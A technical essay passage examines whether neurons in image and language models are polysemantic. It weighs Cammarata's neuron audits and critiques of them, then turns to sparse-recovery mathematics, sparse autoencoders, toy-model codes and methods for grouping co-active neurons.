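Two experiments support the third premise. In the first, Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. In the second, which 高 describes, he cut InceptionV1's layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because no residual stream carries information around it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two detected circles.

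I think the second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Layer 3b is near the input and mostly detects simple shapes such as curves, which appear in nearly every picture. In the toy networks, superposition arose only when concepts were sparse, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that ten neurons in this layer would combine unrelated things. Squeezing a late layer that represents hundreds of rare objects would be a harder test, and the results across sizes come closer to that test.

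As for the last premise, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them start responding to things related to what they already responded to. He also says that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked in language models. He doesn't rule out superposition, which is on a list, reproduced in *I Can See Everything*, of five possible reasons why a neuron looks polysemantic. The others are poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning and recursive generalization. There is no ambiguity for other neurons to resolve if the reason is a poor tool or a poor explanation, but there may be in the other three cases.

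### What the audits counted

The figures that attracted the most attention come from language models, especially the audit of Qwen3-32B. In that audit, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says he included a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He reports roughly similar results for dense models, for mixture-of-experts models (in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons), and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

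He also acknowledges that the figure depends on the layer, the cutoff for weak activations, and what the auditor regards as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count together. Including weaker activations tends to add related side meanings. When he looked more closely at some sets of neurons, and only at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small.

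The auditing tool also sometimes counted too many meanings. It judged each firing only by the text before it, so it listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron when often the next word was "boat". This suggests that some of the 7% have fewer meanings than the audit reported. It also means that the audit mixed two standards, because predicting "boat" is an output-side meaning and responding to text about a ship is an input-side one.

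Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. By the error bound in the previous section, there is at most a 5% chance that a sample of that size is off by more than about 6 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore a fairly small problem here, and it matters more whether another auditor would sort the same 500 neurons the same way.

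Many reports set these figures beside the 1.7% of neurons that his 2023 project at OpenAI found interpretable by its most generous measure. *I Can See Everything* warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like, and there are several reasons for this:

- The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL and the 90% is for Qwen3-32B, a much newer and larger model.
- The 2023 project scored whole neurons, while the Qwen audit counts the two poles separately, which favours single meanings.
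- In 2023 a neuron passed if GPT-4 could write a description from which its activations could be predicted. In 2026 it passed if the auditors judged that it had one main job.

The increase from 1.7% to 70% is within one model, GPT-2 XL, but the two figures use different criteria. A neuron can have one main job that GPT-4 failed to describe in 2023. An auditor can also judge that a neuron has one main job even though no description predicts its firing accurately. Some of the increase surely reflects better tools, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

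Even on the favourable figures, many poles would remain ambiguous. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons with two poles each, or 696,320 poles. If the shares in Qwen3-32B held there too, about 49,000 poles would have two jobs, and another 14,000 to 28,000 would not be understood. Telling which of two jobs a pole is doing takes at most one bit of information from other neurons, much less than researchers once feared. But the count of poles with two jobs leaves out the small offshoots of poles with one main job.

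### When one description is too broad

Neel Nanda's main objection is about where this line falls. The International Business Times reports his view that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. (His separate worry is that a well-understood neuron might play an unexpected part in combination with others.)

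Cammarata partly anticipates this in the essay, writing that little in interpretability depends on where the threshold for "one thing" lies, and that why things share a neuron matters a lot more. That seems right for deciding whether superposition exists, but the threshold matters a great deal to someone working out what a particular firing means, because it determines which differences other neurons have to resolve.

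A shared property is also easier to find than it may seem. Suppose an observer can think of 1,000 properties, and each has a 10% chance of applying to any given kind of input, independently of the others. Two unrelated kinds of input will then share about ten properties on average, and almost certainly at least one. The chance that all of them share a property is about 63% for three kinds, 10% for four and 1% for five. These numbers are invented and real properties aren't independent, but the example suggests that a phrase covering both cats and cars is weak evidence that they share a meaning. It is much stronger evidence if the same phrase goes on to predict flames and fireboats.

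Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the appeal of such phrases with an imaginary neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. These seem unrelated, but all of them come from Italy. With so many kinds of input, the shared origin is unlikely to be a coincidence. Yet "made in Italy" would also cover pasta, marble and scooters. If the neuron didn't fire on those, the description would be wrong, even though it fits everything on the original list.

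This is the danger of judging a description only by the firings it covers. Oikarinen and colleagues' example of "animal", which gets perfect recall for a neuron that fires only on pets, has the same fault. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 pictures in an invented set of 100,000. "Cat face or car front" fits 900 of those and 600 others, so its recall is 0.9 and its precision 0.6. "V shape" fits 980 of the 1,000, but also 3,020 pictures on which the neuron is silent, so its recall is 0.98 and its precision about 0.25. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 0.72 for "cat face or car front" and 0.39 for "V shape". If "V shape" fitted only 200 silent pictures instead of 3,020, its F1 score would be 0.90, well above the other description's. The reported examples for 4e:55 don't determine which case is closer to the truth.

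Some unifying descriptions have passed a better test. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata on a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This supports the description because he couldn't have adjusted it to fit the decoded text. The evidence would be stronger if the neuron did not fire on encoded addresses without "pr".

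*Curve Detectors*, an older study of InceptionV1, offers a more thorough test. It claims that certain neurons detect curves and have no meaningful second function. The study classified images at different levels of activation, not just the strongest, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. Weak activations came from edges and angles, which the paper regards as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. Weak activations in language models deserve the same attention.

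The choice of inputs also matters, because a neuron that has one meaning in ordinary text could have another in text the audit didn't include. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in situations outside the training data.

In mixture-of-experts models, a router determines which tokens each separate block processes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in these blocks look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. Qwen3-32B has no router, so this result doesn't bear directly on the 90% figure,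 but it complicates the claim that the two types of model are about equally clean.

inneratom-ai also measured, in 23 models, how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which fits the idea that larger models learn narrower neurons. The number kept, however, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Narrower meanings for each neuron may therefore come with many more neurons to read together. A test of the 90% claim itself, in which people or models label the neurons afresh, is what inneratom-ai plans next.

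### Neurons that track a word

In language models, a neuron can look polysemantic because it responds to a word such as "bank" whatever its sense. This source of false polysemanticity is easier to measure. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa tested how often it occurs, using 407 words with at least two distinct senses, sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word, and nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

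They compared the neurons active on pairs of sentences of four types: same word and same sense, same word but different sense, different word but same sense, and neither the same. If neurons mainly tracked meaning, synonyms should share more activity than two senses of one word. The reverse was true in all nine models. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}}-M_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{M_{\text{both same}}-M_{\text{both different}}}$$

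where $M$ is the average overlap in activity. A positive value means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so meaning counts for more in later layers but never catches up. For Llama-2-70B the average was 0.45.

For single neurons they use a sense selectivity index, the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two senses divided by the pooled standard deviation:

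$$\mathrm{SSI}_j=\frac{|\mu_A^j-\mu_B^j|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^j}$$

Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if the index is above 2, and sense-blind if the index is below 0.5 and the neuron is active more than the median. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that respond reliably and specifically to one word, without using the sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

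The cutoff of 2 is strict, and about a third of the word detectors fell into neither class. Many of those may respond somewhat differently to the two senses. So the result supports the claim that most word detectors respond similarly to both senses, but not that almost none of them carry information about which sense is meant.

How much polysemanticity this explains depends on how it is counted. Among pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% shared a word form, but the test set consisted of words with several senses, so such pairs were far more common than usual. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word detectors in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 lost that label, and 10.4% did on average across layers. They regard this as a lower bound because they corrected for only the top 50 detectors of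 each word.

Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. In the two models tested, 18–36% of the features active on these words failed to separate the senses, and a dictionary four times as large did hardly any better. A researcher who uses such features to sort a neuron's firings could end up sorting them by word rather than by sense.

The same study gives some support for reading neurons together. From the activations of a group of sense-selective neurons, a simple classifier identified the sense of a word with 91.1% accuracy, against 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9% for sense-blind ones. It identified the word itself with around 85% accuracy from all three groups. Some of the advantage in identifying senses is expected, because Ait Hou and Hwa chose the sense-selective neurons for differing between the senses. But in GPT-2, replacing the activations of neurons selective for one sense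 with their averages also raised the model's prediction error more on that sense than on the other, while doing the same to sense-blind neurons had little effect on either. So when a word detector fires on "bank", other neurons can carry the information about whether the text concerns money or a river, even though the detector itself has only one meaning.

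## When a set of active neurons determines the concept

Whether a layer's activity always identifies which concepts are present depends on how the concepts share its neurons. For idealised networks, exact answers come from sparse recovery, also called compressed sensing, which is the mathematics of when a few measurements are enough to reconstruct a long list of numbers that are mostly zero.

Suppose that a layer has $m$ neurons and represents $n$ concepts. Each concept has a code, a list of $m$ numbers that specifies how strongly the concept activates each neuron. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the code of concept $j$ and $x_j$ is the strength with which that concept is present, the layer's activations are

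$$\mathbf{a}=D\mathbf{x}=\sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where the codes are the columns of the matrix $D$, and most of the $x_j$ are zero on any one input. Working out what a firing means is then a matter of working out $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{a}$. The model assumes that the effects of different concepts add up. In a real layer, the nonlinear function in each neuron can make two concepts together activate it more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

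### Four concepts in three neurons

The example of cat, chair and bread fits this model, with the codes

$$\text{cat}=(1,1,0),\qquad \text{chair}=(1,0,1),\qquad \text{bread}=(0,1,1).$$

Every neuron is polysemantic, but each concept is readable when it is the only one present. The difficulties begin when concepts occur together, or when the layer also represents a fourth concept, hat, with the code $(1,1,1)$:

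| Concepts present | Activations | Neurons that are on |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| Cat and chair | (2, 1, 1) | All |
| Cat and bread | (1, 2, 1) | All |
| Chair and bread | (1, 1, 2) | All |
| Cat, chair and bread | (2, 2, 2) | All |
| Hat | (1, 1, 1) | All |
| Hat at double strength | (2, 2, 2) | All |

Any two of the original three concepts switch on all three neurons, so a record of which neurons are on can't distinguish the pairs. The strengths can. Without hat, the strength of cat is always

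$$x_{\text{cat}}=\tfrac12(a_1+a_2-a_3)$$

because chair and bread each add as much to $a_1+a_2$ as to $a_3$ and therefore cancel. Similar formulas give the other two, so even all three at once are readable.

With hat in the layer, the activation strengths no longer always determine which concepts are present. Cat, chair and bread together produce the same activations as hat at double strength, so the two cases can't be told apart from these neurons alone. Choosing the explanation with the fewest concepts would give "hat", which is wrong whenever the other three are present instead.

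Because of hat, we also need to know which neurons are silent. Neurons 1 and 2 are on for both cat and hat, so we identify cat by neuron 3 being off. A rule that checks only for a small set of *co-activating* neurons, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's wording of the hypothesis, would not distinguish cat from hat.

### The conditions for unique recovery

Suppose at most $s$ concepts are present at once. The activations determine exactly which concepts are present, and how strongly, if every set of $2s$ columns of $D$ is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

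To see why, suppose that two different lists $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ produced the same activations. Then $D(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')=0$. Each list has at most $s$ nonzero entries, so their difference has at most $2s$, and some set of at most $2s$ columns would have to be linearly dependent. Independence rules this out, so two different groups of up to $s$ concepts can't produce the same activations. Since a layer of $m$ neurons has at most $m$ independent columns, $s$ can't exceed $m/2$.

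In the example, any three of the four codes are independent, but all four are not, because $\text{cat}+\text{chair}+\text{bread}-2\,\text{hat}=0$. The condition therefore holds for single concepts ($s=1$) but fails for pairs ($s=2$), since cat and chair together look the same as hat at strength 2 with bread at strength $-1$. If concepts can't have negative strengths, any two of the four can be distinguished from any other two.

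It is hard to check the condition for a large layer, since the number of sets of $2s$ columns is enormous. Even with $D$ known, the search for the explanation with the fewest concepts is NP-hard in general, as *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved a result that leads to a simpler test. It uses the coherence of $D$, which is the largest overlap between any two codes:

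$$\mu=\max_{i\neq j}\frac{|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j|}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert},\qquad s<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

If $s$ satisfies the inequality, the sparsest explanation is unique and can be found by minimising the total strength of the concepts with an ordinary optimisation. The less the codes overlap, the more concepts can be present together under this guarantee. Cat and chair share one of their two neurons, so $\mu=\tfrac12$ and the guarantee covers only one concept at a time. The inequality is stricter than necessary here, because those three codes can in fact be read in any combination.

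The bound has an awkward consequence for the co-activation hypothesis. Suppose that each concept has a code of five equally active neurons, one pole and four others, and that no two codes share more than one neuron. Then $\mu=\tfrac15$, and the guarantee covers only two concepts at once. Codes spread over many neurons can do better, but only up to a limit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the smallest possible coherence for $n$ codes in $m$ neurons as

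$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For 100,000 concepts in the 10,240 neurons of a Gemma 3 4B layer, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.0094, so the coherence test could guarantee recovery of at most 53 concepts active at once. Small sets of neurons, which would make the hypothesis convenient for researchers, therefore have much weaker guarantees than large ones.

### How crowding affects the reading

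Typical combinations of concepts are easier to read than the worst case, which guarantees have to cover. Suppose again that there are 100,000 concepts, each with a code of five neurons chosen at random from the 10,240, and that a concept is read as present whenever all five of its neurons are on. With 100 concepts present, about 4.8% of the neurons are on. An absent concept is then misread as present with probability $0.048^5$, or about one in four million, which gives about 0.02 false readings per input. With 1,000 concepts present, about 39% of the neurons are on, and the number of false readings rises to about 850, almost as many as the true ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how abruptly the method can fail as more concepts are present at once.

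Different combinations of concepts can produce the same activations even when the overlap between each pair of concept directions is small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, which are as far apart as three directions can be. They sum to zero, so if all three concepts are equally present, the activations are the same as if none were.

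Something similar can happen in a single gated neuron, whose activation can be positive or negative. Suppose one concept pushes the neuron up, another pushes it down by the same amount, and each is present independently with probability $p$. When both are present, they cancel and the neuron is silent. Reading positive activations as the first concept and negative ones as the second explains a share $1-p/(1-p)$ of the variance in each concept, which is 99% when $p$ is 1% and 89% when $p$ is 10%. A researcher who studies only the neuron's firings would never see the cases where the concepts cancel.

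How well active neurons identify a set of concepts also depends on the decoding method. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single fixed linear map that recovers every combination of $k$ concepts needs a number of neurons that grows nearly as $k^2$. A method that solves a new optimisation problem for each input needs a number proportional to only $k\log(n/k)$, given suitable codes. The next layer of a network applies fixed weights and a simple nonlinearity, so it can't solve such a problem. A researcher with a good optimisation algorithm might therefore recover distinctions from the co-active neurons that the network itself can't easily use.

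Co-activation determines a neuron's meaning only when few concepts are present, their codes overlap little, and the analysis records how strongly each neuron fires, not just whether it fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski count only the most strongly activated neurons as active, which reduces crowding but may discard weak activations that distinguish concepts.

### When the codes are unknown

So far we have assumed that $D$ is known. In a trained network it isn't, so researchers have to estimate the codes from the activations, usually by training a sparse autoencoder. The resulting dictionary can reproduce the activations accurately without containing the right codes.

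For example, with the four concepts, a learned dictionary that contains cat, chair and bread but not hat can still reconstruct every activation perfectly, because it can express hat as half a cat, half a chair and half a loaf of bread. Only the preference for sparse explanations penalises this dictionary. With codes scaled to length 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the three-part explanation has a total strength of 2.12, while a dictionary entry for hat would need 1.73. The right dictionary therefore scores better, but if hats are rare the improvement will be small, so training might assign the entry to something else. If cats and chairs always occurred together at the same relative strengths, the preference for sparsity wouldn't help, since a single entry for "cat with chair" would explain the data more sparsely than the two true codes.

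Researchers have proved that the codes can be learned in some idealised settings. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a theorem that holds even when there are more concepts than neurons and the number of concepts is unknown. The theorem requires, among other things, that no data point contains more than a fixed number of concepts and that there are at least as many data points as concepts. It identifies the *minimal* set of concepts that accounts for the data, so it would merge the cat and chair that always appear together.

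Sparse autoencoders don't automatically achieve the recovery that such theorems allow. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies data in which concepts occur independently and equally often. It counts recovery as full if the autoencoder finds the true concepts, in any order and possibly with some unused entries. According to the summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the best autoencoder meets this standard only if the concepts are extremely sparse.

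*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to two further gaps between the theory and ordinary practice. It is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn satisfy a condition such as low coherence, which any method would need to recover the strengths uniquely. And an autoencoder computes those strengths in one nearly linear step, which is probably too simple to find the solutions the theory describes. Dictionaries trained on the same activations can also differ between runs.

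These results make the hypothesis hard to verify in real language models. Showing that the activations determine the concepts requires some knowledge of $D$, but the usual method for learning about $D$ is not guaranteed to find the right codes. This problem does not arise in small networks, because the researchers choose the concepts themselves.

### Codes that small networks learn

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five hidden neurons to reproduce ten features of decreasing importance, and examined the best of 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, the network gave each of the five most important features its own neuron and did not represent the other five.

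When each feature was present on about 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important still had their own neurons, but the next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code. Both neurons were on for one feature, only the first for another, and only the second for the third. The idealised incoming weights for these three features are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ respectively, and each neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative.

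These features are easy to read only when they occur one at a time. The two features with opposite weights cancel each other if they are equally strong. Adding $(1,1)$ to either of them gives $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$, which looks like that feature alone. If each feature is present on 30% of inputs, about a third of the inputs that contain any of the three contain more than one. Such errors presumably did little harm to the network's performance because these features were less important.

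When each feature was present in 4% of inputs or fewer, it corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so this is a larger version of the code for cat, chair and bread, with four features sharing each neuron. At 4%, only about one in six inputs with any features has more than one. Elhage and colleagues caution that the hidden neurons had nothing to compute in this experiment, and they doubt how far the codes carry over to real models.

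In a related experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest firings come from its primary feature, while its weaker firings come from a mix of features. How strongly the neuron fires can therefore resolve some of the ambiguity without information about the neurons that fire with it. The co-activation hypothesis covers only strong firings, so a test of it would miss much of the polysemanticity.

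A more recent experiment, reported in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), tested the role of codes directly by training a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 sparse features. An earlier version of the task had seemed to show this kind of shared computation, but other researchers traced the result to an unintended extra term in the target, which the new experiment removed. The network computed the function for only half the features when trained on squared error, but for all of them, through sparse codes, when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily.

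*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that each feature used a code of five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activation onto the neurons of another feature's code, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. The set of active neurons therefore determines what this network outputs. However, the codes arose only under an unusual training objective, and the outputs were about a fifth too weak.

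### Feature channel coding

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for codes in the weights of networks that evaluate logical formulas. They call their theory feature channel coding. To detect that two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ are both true, the network gives both of them positive weights to the same set of neurons, and each neuron in the set computes

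$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+x_j-b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With a suitable $b$, the neuron responds when both inputs are true but not when only one is. The set of neurons is the code, or channel, for that pair.

One of their networks had 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and learned to detect whether both inputs in any of eight specified pairs were true. Neuron 4 responded to four different pairs, including inputs 3 and 11, whose code consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. It responded similarly when inputs 3 and 4 were true, although they aren't one of the specified pairs. The other active neurons distinguish the two cases, because inputs 3 and 11 activate six neurons together, whereas inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4. The network also used some neurons as evidence against a pair. One of these, neuron 3, fired strongly for inputs 3 and 4 and offset the false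 signal.

This network had twice as many neurons as pairs, so it could have given each pair its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training was more likely to find overlapping codes because many more solutions use them. If so, a shortage of neurons doesn't explain every polysemantic neuron, but interpreting these neurons still requires looking at the others that fire with them.

Their most direct test of co-activation used a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. The network had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained four ones in a row. Each possible position of the four ones had a code of 12.77 neurons on average, and two overlapping codes shared an average of 2.35 neurons.

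Adler and colleagues then built a decoder that looks only at the hidden neurons counting as evidence *for* a match. It reports a match at a position if every neuron in that position's code is active enough, with a threshold calculated from the weights. They trained the network 50 times and tested the decoder on 2,000 strings each time:

| | Original network | Decoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms on strings without a match | 0.71% | 6.82% |
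| Misses on strings with a match | 1.65% | 7.66% |
| Exact set of positions correct | Not part of its task | 82.63% |

The last figure overstates how well the decoder locates matches, because about half of the strings have no match and the right answer for them is "none". The decoder gets about 93% of those right, so it finds the exact positions in only about 72% of the strings with a match. Many of its errors are near misses, such as reporting one match when a run of five ones contains two. Even so, 72% is impressive for a task with 125 possible positions, especially as the network was trained only to answer yes or no.

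Unlike a researcher with a language model, Adler and colleagues knew which concepts their decoder should look for, and they read the codes from the weights instead of learning them from activations. The task also limited crowding, since every string with a match had exactly six ones, all within eight neighbouring places. The decoder used the strengths of the activations, in line with the mathematics.

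In other experiments, they increased the number of concepts until the codes broke down. Each concept was now a combination of four inputs. About half the neurons counted as evidence for a match, and about half of their incoming weights were positive. With $j$ hidden neurons, $\ell$ inputs and $k$ combinations, there is therefore room for about

$$\frac{(j/2)(\ell/2)}{4k}=\frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

coding neurons per combination. With 32 of each, that is two. Errors began to accumulate at around this point, for networks of 16, 32 and 64 neurons alike, and the networks seemed to have no alternative way to solve the task. Here very small codes were a sign that the layer was almost full.

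### Searching for sets of neurons that matter jointly

If the concepts are unknown, one could try to examine every combination of neurons. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, do this for a tiny network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden neuron fires when at least one input is on, and another fires only when both are. The first neuron fires for both answers, and when it does, the right answer depends on whether the second also fires. Yerrapati and colleagues list the on/off patterns that occur for each answer and describe them with algebra, but leave open how to handle the computation that larger numbers of neurons would require.

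The computation needed grows exponentially because each extra neuron doubles the number of joint states. A layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ on/off patterns and just as many subsets that might carry a joint meaning. Limiting the size of the sets reduces the number to check, but still leaves too many for a brute-force search. For one neuron in a Gemma 3 4B layer, there are more than 450 trillion possible sets of four others, before counting the two poles separately.

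Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, avoid checking every subset. They record each neuron as $+1$ or $-1$ according to whether it is on, and write the network's output as

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

where the sum runs over all subsets $S$ of the neurons. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ measures how much the output depends on the joint state of the neurons in $S$, beyond what smaller sets explain. An established algorithm can estimate the total weight of a whole family of subsets from samples. If a family has too little weight, it discards all of its members at once. Reing and colleagues adapted the algorithm to use only patterns that real inputs produce, and to reject neurons that merely duplicate others.

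On a synthetic function of four variables hidden among 96 random ones, the method estimated each variable's importance with a total error of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the best competing method. With 50 samples instead of 1,000, its error rose to 0.19. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the method found smaller sets when the network had trained with more dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. This would be expected if dropout makes the network spread information over fewer neurons.

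The evidence from a language model is weaker. Reing and colleagues' method found sets of up to four neurons in layer 10 of RoBERTa, which they used to classify emotions in sentences. They then altered the neurons in these sets on 6,400 sentences, silencing the active ones and setting the others to their average activation. Altering at least one set changed the classification in 32.4% of cases. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate for random sets of the same size. For a sentence about horror-film podcasts, altering neuron 700 alone changed the classification, but altering it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. Such disagreements between a single neuron and its group occurred in only 0.96% of cases.

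The method also discards how strongly each neuron fires, which can be essential, as the cat and chair example shows. Reing and colleagues report that in all their experiments each on/off pattern corresponded to a single set of activations, so nothing was lost. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, however, almost every input will have its own pattern. A pattern that occurs only once identifies its input, but it can't be used to find what that input has in common with others.

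## Grouping firings by the neurons active in the same layer

Almost every input to a large layer produces a unique pattern of activity, so researchers who want to know what a neuron's firings have in common group similar patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, taking one pole at a time.

1. Run the model on a million tokens of text and keep the pole's strongest firings, up to 4,096 of them.
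2. For each firing, record the activation of every neuron in the layer at that token.
3. Mask the neuron itself, and the eight neurons in the layer that are active most often, by setting their entries to zero.
4. Sort the masked lists into 16 groups with a clustering algorithm called k-means.
5. For each group, list the neurons with the most weight in its average pattern.

Masking is needed because every group's list would otherwise include the neuron under study, which is active at all of these firings, and neurons that are nearly always active, neither of which helps distinguish the groups.

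K-means starts with 16 provisional centres, assigns each firing to the most similar centre, replaces each centre with the average of the firings assigned to it, and repeats. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure similarity by the cosine

$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_t,\mathbf{c}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{r}_t\cdot\mathbf{c}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}_j\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the masked list for firing $t$ and $\mathbf{c}_j$ the centre of group $j$. The cosine depends on the proportions between neurons but not on their overall strength. If two neighbours fire at 8 and 2 on one token and at 4 and 1 on another, the two tokens count as identical.

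K-means returns 16 groups whether the pole has one meaning or 30. It also uses the whole layer, so the first four steps don't favour groups that a few neurons could identify. Whether a few neurons can identify the groups has to be tested afterwards.

### An early version for images

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, used a similar procedure on the image classifier Inception V3. They took the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly and recorded the average activation of each of the 2,048 neurons in its layer over the whole image. Then they merged the most similar images step by step until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen distance, and ran k-means with that number of groups. They removed outliers, dropped groups with fewer than five images, and averaged the activation patterns in each remaining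 group to get what they call a concept vector.

Neuron 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes, and to three images with a net-like pattern. The method separated all three kinds, but the net group was too small to keep. The two remaining groups contain only 52 of the 100 images that made the neuron fire most strongly.

The number of meanings found for a neuron depends partly on the chosen distance. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, some of which show scuba divers. Its firings form two groups at distances between about 14 and 17, and one group above that. Neuron 35's firings for apples and for sports scenes stay in separate groups up to a distance of about 28. This is some reason to treat apples and sports scenes as separate meanings, and the divers as a special case of "underwater".

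Eight people then looked at images chosen by the concept vectors. They picked out the intruder in a set of images every time, though this was only 32 answers to four questions, and agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The groups seem coherent, but each concept vector draws on all 2,048 neurons, including the one under study, so the result doesn't show that a few neighbours would be enough to identify a group. Dreyer and colleagues later reported that sorting firings by the circuit that drives the neuron gave more interpretable groups than using activations.

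### Finding sets of co-active neurons directly

K-means puts each firing in exactly one group, although several concepts can be present at the same token and each can activate its own neurons. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation allows for this. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to the MLP activations of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They arranged the activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

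$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, which here means a weighted set of neurons that tend to fire together. Each column of $Y$ gives the strength of every feature at one token. These strengths can't be negative, so features can only be added together. Earlier work on images had found that this constraint tends to produce recognisable parts. The entries of $Z$ can be negative because activations can be, which is why the factorisation is called "semi-nonnegative". The algorithm improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn, and keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$ so that each feature has a limited set of neurons.

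The factorisation starts from the whole layer instead of from one neuron, but it also gives a reading of each neuron's firings. The activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$ is approximately

$$a_i(t)\approx\sum_k Z_{ik}\,Y_{kt},$$

so it splits into a contribution from each feature. Suppose a neuron has weight 2 in a "red" feature and 3 in a "transparency" feature, and that on some token these features have strengths 4 and 0.1. They then contribute 8 and 0.3 to the neuron's activation, and the firing is almost entirely a "red" one. If both features are strong, the method can report that too, whereas k-means would have to choose.

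Shafran and colleagues tested the features much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in their input test, using sentences that a language model wrote either to fit a feature's description or to be neutral. More than 75% of features matched the fitting sentences better on average than the neutral ones. The test is easy to pass, since a feature can do so and still respond to much unrelated text. But the features did about as well as those of large public sparse autoencoders, and better than those of autoencoders with the same number of features and the same data. They also steered the model's output towards the described concept better than the autoencoders' features did.

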